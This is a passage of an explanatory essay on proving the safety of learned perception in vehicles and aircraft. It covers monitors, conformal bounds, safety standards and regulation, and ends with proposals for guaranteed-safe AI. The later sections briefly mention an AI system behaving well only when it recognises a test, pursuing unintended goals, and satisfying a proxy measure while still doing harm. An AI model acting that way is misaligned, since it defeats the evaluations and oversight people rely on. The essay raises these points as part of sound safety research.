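Păsăreanu and colleagues also found a way to prove the taxiing aircraft safe without including the camera or the network in the analysis. They allowed the estimates to take any value, then used a program to compute which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft within 8 metres of the centreline and 35 degrees of the right heading. The result is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, meaning that it rules out only sequences that could take the aircraft outside those limits.

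In Păsăreanu and colleagues' simplest model, the network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, each as one of three values, so there are nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing further right, it has to turn left at once. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left, and only one of them is correct, so the network can be wrong in two ways without putting the aircraft in danger. Engineers can use rules like this as requirements when they train or test the network, and Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses them to help work out its requirements.

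They also turned the assumption into a monitor that reads the network's estimates and aborts the run before a forbidden sequence can cause harm. A model checker confirmed that the monitored aircraft never breaks either limit, however inaccurate the network's estimates are.

A monitor that has only estimates, which could be wrong, can still guarantee safety because the modelled aircraft starts from a known position and each command moves it in exactly one way. The estimates determine the commands, so the monitor can use them to calculate the aircraft's true position by dead reckoning. A gust of wind or a slipping tyre would put a real aircraft somewhere else, and the monitor could not detect the difference. The proof therefore requires an exact model of how the aircraft moves, though it doesn't require representative images.

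In the model, the probability that the monitor has stopped the aircraft and aborted the run also approaches 100% as the run gets longer. A more accurate network delays this but doesn't prevent it.

### Bounds that hold for a whole run

A statistical method called conformal prediction gives a limit on the error without assuming that errors are independent from frame to frame. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, combine it with a proof about the vehicle's motion. (Yuang Geng, who led this work, is not the Geng behind the study of handwritten digits.)

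In its simplest form, the method records the largest perception error in each of N complete runs and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. To get a bound that a new run will respect with probability at least 1 − α, take the error at position

(N + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

With 1,500 runs and α = 5%, the bound is the 1,426th smallest of the runs' largest errors. If a new run comes from the same source as the others, its largest error is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of staying within the bound. Each run counts as a single observation, so this holds even when the frames within a run closely resemble one another, as when perception fails on the same pedestrian in every frame.

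A single error bound for a whole run can be very loose, because a network may perform badly in one place and well everywhere else. Geng and colleagues divide the vehicle's possible states into regions and calculate a bound for each, splitting the 5% among them. A second program then computes every position the vehicle could reach if the errors took any values within those bounds. This calculation is a proof that covers even the worst combination of errors within the bounds.

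They tried this on two small simulated vehicles, with 4,000 runs for each. One was a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 lidar readings at a time. They showed with 95% confidence that it stays at least 21 centimetres from the walls during a 5-second run. A competing method, whose bounds vary with time instead of position, gave just under 20 centimetres. The other was a toy car that locates itself from blurred images and has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. For this car, the new method reduced the total size of the computed sets by 21%, but took 256 hours of computing instead of 48.

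The runs have to match future use in starting positions, sensor noise and controller. The controller matters because it determines where the vehicle goes. If an engineer improves the steering, the car will pass through different positions, where the network may make different errors, so the engineer has to collect the runs again.

A 95% guarantee is also far too weak for a road vehicle, even though a run that breaks the bound may still end safely. Conformal prediction doesn't require developers to assume that frames are independent, but a stronger guarantee would still take a great deal of data. The position in the ranking can't be higher than N, the number of runs, so N has to be at least 1/α − 1. For a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the bound, developers would need at least 999,999 runs, and more if they divide that chance among several regions.

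Missed detections need separate treatment, because when the network misses a pedestrian, it gives no distance estimate whose error can be measured. Counting each miss as an infinite error would make the bound useless. If an approach lasts 20 frames and the network misses the pedestrian in 1% of them independently, about 18% of approaches contain at least one miss, so the 95% bound would be infinite. For the emergency brake, it would make more sense to record the longest run of consecutive misses in each approach and calculate a bound on that.

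### Acting on the worst plausible state

Contracts are harder to use while a car is driving, because the car doesn't know the true state that the contract refers to. Miao and colleagues use the contract to work out which true states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of them were real. The emergency brake's contract allows an error of up to 1 metre, so an estimate of 40 metres means that the pedestrian is between 39 and 41 metres away, and the car would respond as if the distance were 39.

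They proved that the corrected system stays safe under two main assumptions. The true state must always be on the list, and any command that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one.

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated car that follows another vehicle along a lane. The car used two existing networks, YOLOv8 to find the vehicle and LaneNet to find the lane. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, three steering programs and six kinds of weather. When the controller received the true state, all 54 were safe. When it received the networks' estimates instead, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. In all 45 scenarios with fog or rain, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

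The correction rescued 33 of those 45, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish. In the other 12, the true state was missing from the list at some point. Miao and colleagues had used a neural network to learn the lists from about 5,000 examples, and on new data a list contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The theorem requires every list to contain the true state, but at that rate, ten independent estimates would all do so only about 40% of the time.

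The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering program, 12 with another and only 6 with the third. The assumption about riskier states may be part of the reason, since it suits braking much better than steering. Braking hard enough for a pedestrian at 39 metres is also enough for one at 41. But if a car might be half a metre left or right of the lane's centre, the two possibilities are equally risky and call for opposite corrections. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk score by trial and error, so the proof doesn't establish that the score meets the condition.

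The researchers deliberately chose weather that would make the networks fail, so the 73% rescue rate doesn't predict the rate on ordinary roads. The experiment does show that the controllers were adequate and that perception caused the failures.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The controllers in that experiment already used a well-known safety rule for braking. It comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. For a car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least

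v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the car's speed, ρ (rho) is its response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, and b is the braking it can be relied on to produce. For the vehicle ahead, u is its speed and B is the hardest it might brake. With a stationary obstacle, no acceleration and the emergency brake's figures, the required gap is again 35 metres. If both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 10 metres.

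A car that keeps this gap and brakes in time can't run into the vehicle ahead, as long as the numbers in the formula are right. Two of them, the gap and u, come from perception. Suppose the vehicle ahead is doing 15 metres per second but the network estimates 20. The car needs a gap of 21 metres, but the formula gives 10. The rule is mathematically correct, so it supplies something like the correctness half of a perception contract, but the other half still needs evidence.

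This fits what Miao and colleagues found. The braking rule worked in every scenario when the car had the true state, but didn't prevent the failures when the car relied on its networks. (Some of those failures were lane departures, which no braking rule could have prevented.)

RSS also requires a car to be careful where its view is limited, such as beside a row of parked vehicles. But the car first has to recognise that something is blocking its view.

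### Monitors and the ground truth problem

Ideally, a runtime monitor would trigger a fallback whenever the perception error exceeded the assumed limit. But the monitor can't measure this error, because it is the difference between the estimate and the ground truth, and the car has only the estimate. If the car had another reliable source for the true distance, it could brake using that instead of the network's estimate.

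A monitor can still look for signs of perception errors. It can check whether successive estimates are physically possible. For example, a stationary pedestrian who was 40 metres away can't be 55 metres away a tenth of a second later. It can also compare sensors, or check whether the image looks unlike the training images. These checks catch erratic errors better than steady ones. If a network reports every distance as half its true value, the pedestrian still appears to get closer smoothly, and if it never detects the pedestrian, the road appears empty, so the output looks plausible in both cases.

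The Simplex architecture has the same difficulty. The rule for switching to the backup controller uses a distance, so the proof depends on that distance being reliable, whether it comes from the camera network or from a lidar and its software. Any such proof has to rely on some perception, because a controller can't avoid an obstacle that nothing has detected.

Certified Control, by Jackson and colleagues, makes this trusted part very small by requiring the driving software to justify each action with signed lidar readings. But those readings still have to be right. A beam that hits a mirror-like surface can bounce off and return from something further away, so the reading seems to show a clear line through the mirror. A signpost could also fit between neighbouring beams, which are 14 centimetres apart at a distance of 40 metres if the angle between them is 0.2 degrees.

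Someone may step into a clear path, so the monitor that checks the readings also has to leave a wide margin at the sides of the road or rely on a prediction of whether anyone will. Relying on a prediction makes the trusted part of the system larger again.

### When stopping is dangerous

Most fallbacks for cars end in a stop, and a sudden stop can itself cause a crash. Suppose the monitor triggers full braking at 20 metres per second, and a human driver is following 30 metres behind at the same speed. The car stops in 25 metres, so the driver has 55 metres in which to stop. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver uses up 30 metres before braking. At 6 metres per second squared, stopping takes another 33. The driver hits the car at

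√(20² − 2 · 6 · 25) = 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h

If a monitor brakes for a false alarm and the driver behind hits the car, the monitor has caused a crash that wouldn't otherwise have happened. A proof that the car never hits anything in front of it doesn't rule this out. A monitor that triggers at the slightest doubt therefore isn't necessarily the safest, and engineers have to weigh missed hazards against needless stops, as Uber did before the Tempe crash.

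Braking gently and pulling over avoids some of this danger but needs more perception, because the car has to detect what is beside it. An aircraft about to land can't stop, so its fallback is to climb away and try again, which requires a working engine and clear airspace.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a fallback can go wrong. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started the planned response of pulling over out of traffic, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars the following month to change how they respond after a collision.

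Staying put would have been much safer in that case, but it could be the worst choice on a railway crossing. A car can choose correctly only if it perceives where it is and what is around it.

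## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

Regulators already have to decide whether cars with learned perception may use public roads, although nobody can prove that the perception works. One argument for formal guarantees is that the law will require them, because industries such as aviation have strict safety rules. Whether that is right depends on what the rules require, and most of them date from when people wrote all software line by line.

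### Tracing a requirement to code

In conventional software assurance, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check the code. In the emergency brake, the controller has a complete chain, but the perception network doesn't:

| | Controller | Perception network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Brake fully when the estimated distance is 40 metres or less | Detect pedestrians |
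| Code | `if (distance <= 40) brake = 1;` | A loop that multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results |
| Tests | Distances of 39, 40 and 41 metres | A collection of labelled images |

The code that runs a neural network to detect pedestrians could grade fruit instead if someone loaded different weights. An inspector can therefore read the code to check the arithmetic, but not to find out whether the network recognizes pedestrians. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, similarly notes that people can trace ordinary source code to functional requirements but can't directly trace what a machine has learned.

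The links also have to work in reverse, so that every line of code can be traced back to a requirement. Engineers check this with structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise. If tests based on the requirements never reach a line, either a test is missing or the line does something nobody asked for. This check is nearly useless for a neural network. A single photo makes the loop run all its instructions and usually produces both positive and negative totals, which exercises both outcomes of the "replace with zero" step.

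Testers can count units instead, and require each one to be on in at least one test and off in another. This is a version of neuron coverage. Suppose a network should output the gap between two numbers from 0 to 1, but training has produced

y = max(0, x₁ − 3x₂) + max(0, x₂ − 3x₁)

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the right answer, 1, and each unit is on for one of them and off for the other. Neuron coverage is therefore complete, and every test has passed. But for the input (0.9, 0.5), the network outputs 0 instead of the gap, 0.4.

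Full coverage doesn't show that ordinary code is correct either. For example, any test that searches a non-empty list runs the faulty line in binary search, yet the test can still pass. An engineer who finds an uncovered line of code can read it and either explain or delete it, but an uncovered unit in a neural network has no requirement of its own to compare it with.

### The road-vehicle standards

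ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D based on how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. A rating of D calls for the most rigorous methods. The standard's software part includes code inspection and structural coverage, and in workshops reported by Borg, Englund and colleagues in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), Swedish automotive experts confirmed that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of neural networks. The paper recommends putting a "safety cage" around the network, much like the monitor and backup in the Simplex architecture, and testing the whole system in simulation.

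ISO 26262 doesn't require proof, even for code that people wrote. Its list of methods for verifying software units marks formal verification as "recommended" at levels C and D, where inspection is "highly recommended". At levels A and B, it makes no recommendation for or against formal verification.

A network can miss a pedestrian without any malfunction, with the chips working and the weights exactly as training left them. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The orange vehicle that made a network miss traffic cones was an unknown hazard until testing with VerifAI revealed it. Engineers could then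 retrain the network or narrow the operational design domain, and test again. Developers can't list the hazards they don't know about, so evidence that few remain has to come from searching for them and from driving the car.

ISO/PAS 8800, which followed in December 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles. (A PAS is a specification that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.) Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, then have to show that the training and test data suit the component's requirements. This partly restores traceability by linking requirements to data instead of code. An engineer can link "detect people in wheelchairs" to several thousand labelled images of wheelchair users and to the network's miss rate on them. The developer still has to justify how many images are enough and how varied they must be.

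UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, applies to products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case but sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. For perception, the developer has to address, among other things, which types of object the system distinguishes and how often it misses them.

Ghalan and colleagues see the same difficulty in all four standards, which assume engineers can list the ways a component might fail. The best-performing steering networks fit this assumption least because they go straight from pixels to a steering command, with no separate pedestrian detector for which anyone could write a requirement.

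### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It splits a broad claim into narrower ones until each has its own evidence. Carmakers know the format because ISO 26262 already requires a safety case argument, as MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes.

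For the emergency brake, the broad claim might be that on dry roads in daylight, at up to 20 metres per second, the car stops before it hits a stationary pedestrian who is in plain view. With the braking figures used earlier, a fragment of the case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What carries it |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops in time if the network never overestimates the distance by more than 1 metre and never misses three frames in a row | Calculation of stopping distance, verified controller code | Proof |
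| The brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared within half a second | Track tests with worn tyres and a full load | Test data |
| The network stays within both limits in at least 99.9% of approaches | 3,000 recorded approaches, none outside the limits | Test data, with 95% confidence |
| The recorded approaches resemble those the car will meet | Comparison of clothing, age, light and street type with survey data | Judgement |
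| When the network fails, a lidar backup usually stops the car | Verified switching logic, tests of both sensors, study of shared causes | Proof, test data and judgement |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Comparison with human drivers | Judgement |

The proof in the top row still holds after retraining because it doesn't use the network's weights. The results from the 3,000 approaches apply only to the version tested, so the developer has to record or replay the approaches for every new version.

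Even at 99.9%, a fleet that meets 100,000 pedestrians a day could also have 100 approaches a day outside the limits. Many would end harmlessly, since three misses in a row matter only near the braking threshold, but 100 a day is far too many to ignore. Supporting a claim of no more than one such approach a year would take about 110 million recorded approaches without a violation. The safety argument therefore has to rely heavily on the lidar backup, and the evidence for that backup includes a judgement about whether anything, such as spray from a lorry, could defeat both sensors at once.

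Proofs about the network could support the test data. Ghalan and colleagues offer their steering bounds as safety-case evidence for levels of fog or darkness in which nobody has driven the car. An assessor would still need a reason to believe that the blended images resemble real fog.

### Arguing for a decision already made

Safety cases have an advantage over proofs because they can cover physical conditions such as worn tyres. Most of the claims in the table could never be proved mathematically, and an assessor who accepted only proofs would have to ignore everything that connects the top row to a real street. Writing the claims down also makes it possible to discover that they are wrong. If cars in service record three consecutive misses in one approach out of 200, the 99.9% claim is false, and the company has to withdraw it or repair the network.

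But the company that writes the safety case also wants to sell the car. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 versions of one program, has argued that engineers told to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather they looked for ways it could be unsafe.

In 2006 a British air force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

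This criticism is serious, but it also applies to proofs, since a team can choose a convenient environment model. The better remedy is probably an independent assessor who can see the raw data and reject the case. UL 4600 requires independent assessment, but a company can choose the assessor, so the assessment's value depends on how willing that person is to reject the case.

### Stricter limits in aviation

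Aviation authorities classify software by the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and level C is for software whose failure would, for instance, greatly increase the crew's workload. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires more thorough evidence at each higher level. Its supplement DO-333 lets developers use formal proof in place of some tests, but doesn't require them to.

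SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a companion guideline for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it applies only up to level C. A network that guided a landing in fog on its own would almost certainly belong in level A, so its developer couldn't use the guideline.

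The two organisations say the cap guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. The amount of testing needed also supports the cap. Aviation rules allow a failure with level C consequences about once in 100,000 flight hours, and 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each could check that limit by completing a year without a failure. No such test could come close to checking the limit for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion hours. Regulators don't assign failure rates to software itself, but the comparison suggests that statistical evidence stops being practical at roughly level C.

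Within the cap, draft ED-324 relies on measured performance. SAE International and EUROCAE call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

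The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, is at a similar stage. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and it planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In June 2026 it released a new draft of its technical guidance (EASA, 2026). The guidance now extends to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. Comments on the draft closed in August.

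In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out the evidence it expects from developers. They should define what the system is for and where it may operate, show that their data are representative, test robustness and monitor performance in service. EASA concedes that requirements passed down from the aircraft may not fully describe how a learned system behaves. It doesn't ask for a proof to fill that gap, but it suggests that software tools may need no approval of their own if something else fully and independently checks their outputs. Jackson and colleagues' lidar monitor is based on the same reasoning, since it checks each proposed action and leaves the network unverified.

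### The law in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring their cars after release. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the cars must also drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules set no single pass mark for meeting that standard. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as the draft's main way to show that a vehicle is safe enough for the market.

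The required contents of that safety case are less settled. UN delegates were still drafting guidance on evidence in the spring and expected to discuss a revised version in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

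The rules come in two versions. One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives those countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, this version will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month. The other version is a template that countries, including the United States and China, can write into their own law. China published a mandatory standard for automated driving the same day as the treaty notice. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

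The European Union has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to their preamble, the vehicle must pass tests, and the manufacturer must also supply documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk to passengers and other road users.

The European Union's AI Act treats AI safety components in many regulated products as high-risk, but cars and aircraft belong to a group of products to which most of its requirements don't apply directly. Instead, the European Commission has to take the requirements into account when it writes the rules for those industries. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, moved machinery such as factory robots into the same group. It also postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, because the supporting technical standards were late. Where the requirements do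 apply, systems must have "appropriate" accuracy and robustness. The required tests use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer sets in advance, and they fall far short of a proof over all cases.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. NHTSA can test vehicles against its standards afterwards and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. One standard, adopted in 2024 with compliance originally due in 2029, covers automatic emergency braking. Its tests include pedestrian dummies on a track in daylight and darkness. Passing these tests shows that a car stops for those dummies in those positions.

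Much of the American evidence therefore comes after release, as it did with Waymo's recalls. Companies must report crashes that involve automated driving, and in March NHTSA (2026) asked to extend a lighter version of this requirement for three more years. States can be stricter, as California was when it barred Waymo from its freeways. After the Tempe crash, NTSB (2019) urged NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests on public roads, and to check whether the safeguards were adequate. The UN template would go further by requiring a valid safety case. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on whether the template conflicts with American standards. The US government can decline to adopt the template if it gives the UN a written reason.

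None of these standards or laws requires a formal proof that a perception component works. Aviation comes closest, but it handles the lack of proof by keeping learned components out of the most critical functions. Regulators could hardly require such a proof when nobody can specify what correct perception is. They could require proof of narrower claims that engineers already know how to state, such as the top row of the brake's safety case, but so far they have left that to the manufacturer.

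## Whether more general AI systems can be given guarantees

Some researchers want proofs for general-purpose AI systems, although regulators don't require a proof that the neural network that interprets a car's camera images works. A general-purpose system, such as the model behind a chatbot, can write software, give medical advice and plan experiments. If it helped someone make a biological weapon, or pursued goals its developers never intended, one failure could kill more people than any airliner crash. This potential harm strengthens the case for a guarantee, but a guarantee is also harder to obtain because the system faces a much wider range of situations than a car does.

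Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out this case at length in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group includes the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Sanjit Seshia, who helped devise the three-input scheme for verification. They point out that users got round ChatGPT's safety rules within a day of its release, even though it had been evaluated for months. Unlike an emergency brake, a more general AI system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

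One argument for guarantees is a comparison with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The example is a good argument for having a theory but a weaker one for proofs, because bridge engineers work with estimates and safety margins.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

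The proposal has three components. A world model, like E in the three-input scheme, describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification, like Φ, states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or proves a limit on the chance that it doesn't. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each proposed output before anything acts on it, much as Jackson and colleagues' lidar monitor does for a car.

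Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | 5: no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 4: logical rules in which neural networks decide what some of the words refer to | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
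| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, but the other two components matter just as much. Akinwande and colleagues' proofs about the small emergency brake would rate about 9 for verification, since they cover every image the modelled camera can produce. The camera model would rate only 1, though, because a neural network generates those images.

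### Provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already made the bolder claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. The paper argues that even the most intelligent system "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible".

Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose building proof checks into the equipment that AI depends on. Chips would run only programs that carry a safety certificate, and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. If terrorists asked an AI system to design a virus, they would face checks in the design software, the data centre, the synthesis machine and the drones.

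The quoted sentence is true of mathematics, but a proof can only show that something is impossible in a model. For example, Bentley's proof showed that binary search could never read a negative position, but the algorithm did so when it ran on a real computer.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small working example. A neural network learned to add numbers, and an automated tool turned what it had learned into ordinary Python code. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen. Addition suits this method because everyone agrees on the right answer. Tegmark also proposed a law against AGI without quantitative safety bounds, like the laws that stop companies selling untested drugs.

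### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone can supply the world model. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check the design of its landing computer for internal errors, but the check did not cover the landing itself or the possibility of a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

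Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Proving that a DNA sequence can't hurt anyone requires knowing what it does inside a human body. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said such a proof would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

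Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has models based on those laws. This is a decent answer to an older worry, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a proof about AI might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. It doesn't help much with the virus, because nobody can calculate the course of an infection from the laws of particle physics.

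Dickson next objects that making predictions from the laws also requires data about the starting conditions, which nobody has. Researchers at Google mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Mapping a whole brain in that detail would take 1.4 billion terabytes, and people would have to correct the map's errors by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe. No proof can establish that an observation is correct. The proof for the emergency brake has the same weakness on a small scale, because it relies on a distance that the network has to estimate.

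Dickson probably asks for more detail than a proof needs. A model can describe people loosely, by listing everything they might do and requiring the AI system to be safe in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and understandably. But if the list includes too much, no system can pass. For example, no self-driving car could be proven safe if other drivers might swerve at any moment. A chatbot held to the same standard couldn't explain how to chop an onion, because some possible reader would use the knife to hurt someone.

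A guarantee against harm also requires a definition of harm. Dickson notes that even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears in the wrong context. Carmakers can avoid defining a pedestrian by requiring the whole car to keep its distance from obstacles, but there is no similar measurement for whether a piece of advice will cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague. They also warn against substituting something easier to measure, because an AI system that plans well may find ways to satisfy the measure while still doing harm. A brake doesn't pose this risk, so its specification can be less precise.

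Dickson's last objection is that even a correct proof about a DNA synthesiser doesn't show that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. Similarly, someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer it runs on. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys if it detects tampering. That would help, though people would still have to trust the manufacturer.

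### Narrow tasks and probabilistic bounds

The proponents' case is stronger when they promise less. In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, which is a smaller task than proving that an AI system will behave well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, chips that work only in a permitted place, and DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens.

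Software engineers know how to prove that the synthesiser will never make a sequence on a given list, because this only involves comparing strings of letters. Proving that it will never make anything harmful would require biological knowledge we don't have. The narrower guarantee is well worth having, but the synthesiser could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

Software proofs have a similar limit. One reader of Dickson's post observed that a programmer might prove a program has no memory errors, because that depends only on the program and the machine it runs on. Proving that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database would require a model of every system it might contact.

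Another way to promise less is to accept a probability. If the world model is wrong with a chance of at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the guarantee should hold in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand, this comes to only 37% after 1,000 steps. Keeping it at 99% would require an ε of about one in 100,000. Engineers could try to measure ε for a taxiing aircraft by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, but it's hard to see how they could estimate it for a catastrophe that has never occurred. A measured ε may also be far too low if the AI system, or a person using it, is searching for the places where the model is wrong.

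Dalrymple and colleagues offer allowing for model errors in this way as one of their replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least written down where regulators and the public can dispute them. That seems right, and it's an advantage over informal assurances. They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs an accurate model of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan that might. The attacker's model can also consist of learned weights that nobody else understands.

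### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million to test these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first directed, aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine British teams were to develop the methods for such guarantees.

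ARIA has since changed much of that plan. In late 2025 it cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because AI had advanced faster than expected, which disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director, and her revised programme thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

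The results ARIA highlights from the original plan are modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Newer funding is going to software and hardware. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for products in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed a further deadline on 31 October 2026, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified components. The programme ends in late 2027.

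The programme has moved towards the kind of system that even Dickson considers worth verifying. ARIA didn't say that guarantees for physical systems had failed, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to power grids and medical devices as the tools improve.

### Proofs that AI writes

Until recently, a proof about real software took years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about 435 verified lines per person per year. Ammann reports that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter.

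AI has made this kind of work far faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its Claude model wrote 13 million lines of machine-checked proof in 11 days. The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced a project with a company called Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. (A library is a collection of code that other programs reuse.)

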